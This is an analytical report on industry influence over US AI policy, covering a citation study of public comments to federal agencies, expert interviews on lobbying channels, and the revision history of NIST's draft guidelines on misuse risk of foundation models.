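The new dates don't depend on the Commission finishing its work. The listed uses are due to come under the rules on 2 December 2027, just under a year away, and the final guidelines and most of the standards are still missing. If they arrive late again, companies can repeat the argument that worked in 2026 and cite that outcome as a precedent.

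## Evidence in public comments on US federal AI policy

Information capture is Wagner's term for the advantage that well-resourced groups gain by sending regulators large volumes of technical material. AI is a likely field for it because a few companies know far more about the most capable models than any agency does. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in public comments to US agencies on AI. They counted the sources each comment cited and found that, in comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer than universities, governments, civil society groups or trade associations.

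### How the researchers counted evidence

The researchers, from the University of Washington, searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for eight terms such as "large language model". From the 208 results, they kept 40 requests for comment from ten agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led the government to publish something in response, such as guidance, a white paper or a report. Some were proposed rules and others were requests for information, in which an agency asks the public questions, often before drafting anything.

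The 40 requests drew 13,698 comments, of which the researchers kept 2,664. They dropped 10,452 for being shorter than two pages, and individuals had written about 80% of those. They also removed near-identical letters from mass campaigns and all but the first document attached to each comment. Businesses submitted 709 of the remaining comments, more than any other group.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to extract the citations, with separate instructions for comments that used hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They compared its output with 101 comments marked up by hand. About 80% of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the hand-marked ones.

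The researchers then sorted 26,540 citations into websites (54%), research articles (20%), government sources (19%) and law (6%). Simple rules classified most of them, for example by treating any address ending in .gov as a government source. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched the web to identify many of the rest, and 620 of the 623 answers the researchers checked were right. The tool that sorted organisations into types was less reliable, at 84% accuracy on a test set of 100. Such errors add noise, but they wouldn't create a twofold gap between groups unless they occurred mostly in one group.

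### Who cited what

In the researchers' model, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations, so they compared groups at equal length. They also allowed for some organisations citing more than others of the same type, and for some requests drawing more citations. The first column of figures in the table is the predicted number of citations in a comment of typical length. The other columns compare each group with business, so 2.0 means twice as many citations of that kind. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

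| Commenter | Predicted citations | Research articles | Government sources | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Governments | 8.6 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Civil society | 9.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Governments, universities and civil society clearly supplied much more research than business, but on law only the civil society figure is reliably higher. Universities cited about as much law as companies did, and the government figure is too uncertain to interpret. Tran and colleagues summarise all three groups as supplying significantly more research and law than business, which overstates the results on law.

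Trade associations, which mostly represent companies, cited more law relative to companies than any other group did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write from experience while their associations make the legal case. If so, it is misleading to judge industry by the firms' comments alone. An agency that receives a letter with few sources from an AI company and a heavily footnoted one from the company's association has heard from the same interest twice.

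Even so, universities and civil society groups supplied most of the research cited to the agencies. By the researchers' count, they accounted for 64% of the 3,812 works that organisations cited, while business and trade associations together accounted for 1,191, or 31%.

Preprints, papers posted before peer review, made up 42% of the citations to research articles. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they cited preprints. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication.

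### Citing one's own work

The researchers expected companies to cite themselves more than other commenters did, because an earlier study of public health consultations had found that the food industry did. They counted a self-citation whenever a comment cited its organisation's own website or a paper with an author from that organisation. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 55.8% cited themselves at least once, and no type of organisation differed reliably from the others.

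The 38 organisations that cited themselves most made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 55%. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions, none of which Tran and colleagues name. Tran and colleagues conclude that any risk of capture through comments comes from a few organisations that repeatedly submit their own evidence, not from industry as a whole.

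That conclusion assumes that all self-citation is alike, which is doubtful. A university employs thousands of researchers in unrelated fields, so a law clinic that cites a computer scientist at the same university counts as citing itself. This may help explain why 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses. A company that cites its own safety tests in a comment on safety testing has a more direct stake in the results.

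The researchers also write in their discussion that business commenters most often refer to their own research, but the paper's figures contradict this. The figures do show that when companies cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, compared with 39% for universities. The company percentage is based on only 117 citations, and the researchers present the pattern as a question for further study.

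### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Tran and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction from Roger Pielke's 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. Issue advocates use evidence to narrow a policymaker's choice to the option they prefer, while honest brokers use it to widen or clarify the choice. For example, if an agency asked how developers should test models for dangerous capabilities, an issue advocate might cite only studies in which companies tested their own models well. An honest broker would set out testing by companies, outside testers and government, with the evidence on each.

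The researchers classify civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cited every type of source at two to three times the rate of businesses. They classify companies as issue advocates, whose comments rely more on status and experience than on outside evidence. Universities and governments are closer to "science arbiters", who supply facts in a field they know well.

The data do not fully support these labels. A campaign group can cite forty sources of four types, all supporting the same ban, and the method would make it look like an honest broker. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record which options a comment supported or how it used each citation, and that they measure only a comment's capacity to broaden the evidence. A better test would check whether comments cite work that weakens their own position.

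### Does this rule out information capture?

Tran and colleagues are careful to conclude only that they found little support for public comments "alone" being a means of information capture. Their claim that businesses do not supply more technical information than others is less careful, because they counted citations, and much of what regulators need from companies has no citation. For example, an engineer might explain over six pages how a company filters dangerous biology out of its training data, with results from internal tests, without citing anything. That comment would score zero in this study, although it could be the most useful one the agency received and the hardest for anyone else to check.

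The website category causes a similar problem because it combines news stories and blog posts with technical reports that companies publish on their own sites, where AI developers often describe their models. So the low share of research in company comments partly reflects where companies publish. The researchers also excluded supplementary attachments, which sometimes contained research papers.

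The researchers also did not measure whether the comments had any effect. Many of the requests had not led to regulation, so they had no outcome to compare with the comments. Even an agency's visible response to comments may not show influence. The researchers cite Love's finding that in 854 federal rules, about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text.

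The study also leaves out meetings, hearings and how the research was produced. If a company pays for a professor's laboratory and a civil society group later cites the professor's paper, the study counts the citation as evidence from civil society. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that other scholars study how research is produced, and that companies have a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

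### What policy experts said

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examined these other channels in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts worked in Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

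| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| Status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

Only one expert mentioned overload, citing as a possible example the many industry comments on a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. This agrees with what Tran and colleagues found nearly three years later. But nine experts named the opposite tactic, withholding information. One example was OpenAI, which released less information about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models. A company that withholds information would also cite few sources in its comments,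 so the low citation counts are as consistent with Wei and colleagues' account of information management as with the absence of capture.

The experts' worries about research also affect how to read the university figures. They said that companies fund laboratories and that academics depend on companies for the computing power large models need. They did not think companies were always buying opinions. A former congressional staff member said companies can support researchers who already agree with them, which changes whose work gets done without compromising any researcher's independence.

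Most of the experts did not believe that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues count policy as captured only when industry influence has led to an outcome that harms the public interest, so heavy lobbying alone is not enough. Where the experts feared capture, most expected it to lead to weak rules or none, and few expected large companies to use strict rules to keep out competitors.

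The counts reflect what a small group of informed people noticed and don't measure how much influence each channel has. Showing the interviewees a list may have prompted some answers. The interviews are also dated. For example, one expert said that AI developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully, which is no longer true. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is much more pessimistic, describing AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

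### NIST's guidelines on misuse

One set of US AI safety guidelines has a detailed enough record to show who asked for what. In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then a unit of NIST, published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). These voluntary guidelines advise developers on how to stop people from using powerful general-purpose models to do things such as make biological weapons or attack computer systems. Comments were due by 9 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

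The institute published a second draft on 15 January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. The main changes it lists are more detail on how to evaluate models, new appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse, advice for companies other than developers, and guidance suited to open models, whose files anyone can download. NIST also put more emphasis on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what already exists. For example, if a chatbot gives information about a toxin that is in any chemistry textbook, the marginal risk is close to zero.

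This approach benefits developers, because they aren't held responsible for dangers that already existed. It is also sensible, since a guideline that treated textbook chemistry as an emergency would waste effort. The risk is that each new model looks only slightly more dangerous than the last, and nobody is held responsible for the total increase in danger.

Several organisations published their requests to the institute. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, asked it to be more open about how little anyone could yet measure. ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), written by the think tank's Center for Data Innovation, made four recommendations, including incident reporting. Two non-industry groups also commented, the think tank IAPS on the first draft and the Center for AI Policy in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).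 The table compares some of these requests with the second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

| Who asked | Request | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| SIIA | Label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance is lacking | A footnote accepts that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully |
| SIIA | Allow for differences between models | More on open models, and practices may vary with a developer's size and resources |
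| ITIF | A way to report misuse after release | The public can report incidents to the police, incident databases and companies |
| IAPS | Rearrange the seven objectives to follow a model's life | Still seven objectives, with a diagram placing them in the lifecycle |
| Center for AI Policy | More detail on timing over a model's life | Added, according to the Center |

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that IBM and Meta helped found, announced that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stricter AI laws, was also pleased to see its feedback reflected. Both may be right, since much of the new material made the guidelines longer and more specific, which commenters on all sides had reason to want. NIST did not say which comments led to which changes. The Federal Register notice for the second draft says only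 that the draft includes changes based on the comments. Industry probably helped bring about the changes on open models and marginal risk, which suit developers best, but the record doesn't show that its comments were decisive.

The second round of comments closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. This is unusual, because on the day NIST released the first draft, it also finalised three other AI documents it had released as drafts earlier that year. Researchers have continued to use the January 2025 draft. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a July 2026 paper on testing whether language models can help with weapons, cites it.

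Politics explains the delay better than lobbying does. The institute wrote the draft partly to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked five days after the second draft appeared. The government later renamed the institute CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that CAISSI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. If White House officials now direct its work, companies have reason to take their requests to them, and those requests would not appear in NIST's consultation records.

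NIST still asks outsiders for comment. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere, and in November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a published report of their views. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST now uses in such documents.) On 24 November CAISSI requested comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift means how much a model improves what a person can do, such as how much further a novice gets with a laboratory procedure with a chatbot's help. This is close to the marginal risk that developers should assess under the unfinished guidelines, so companies that want to influence how they test for misuse can now comment on this draft too.
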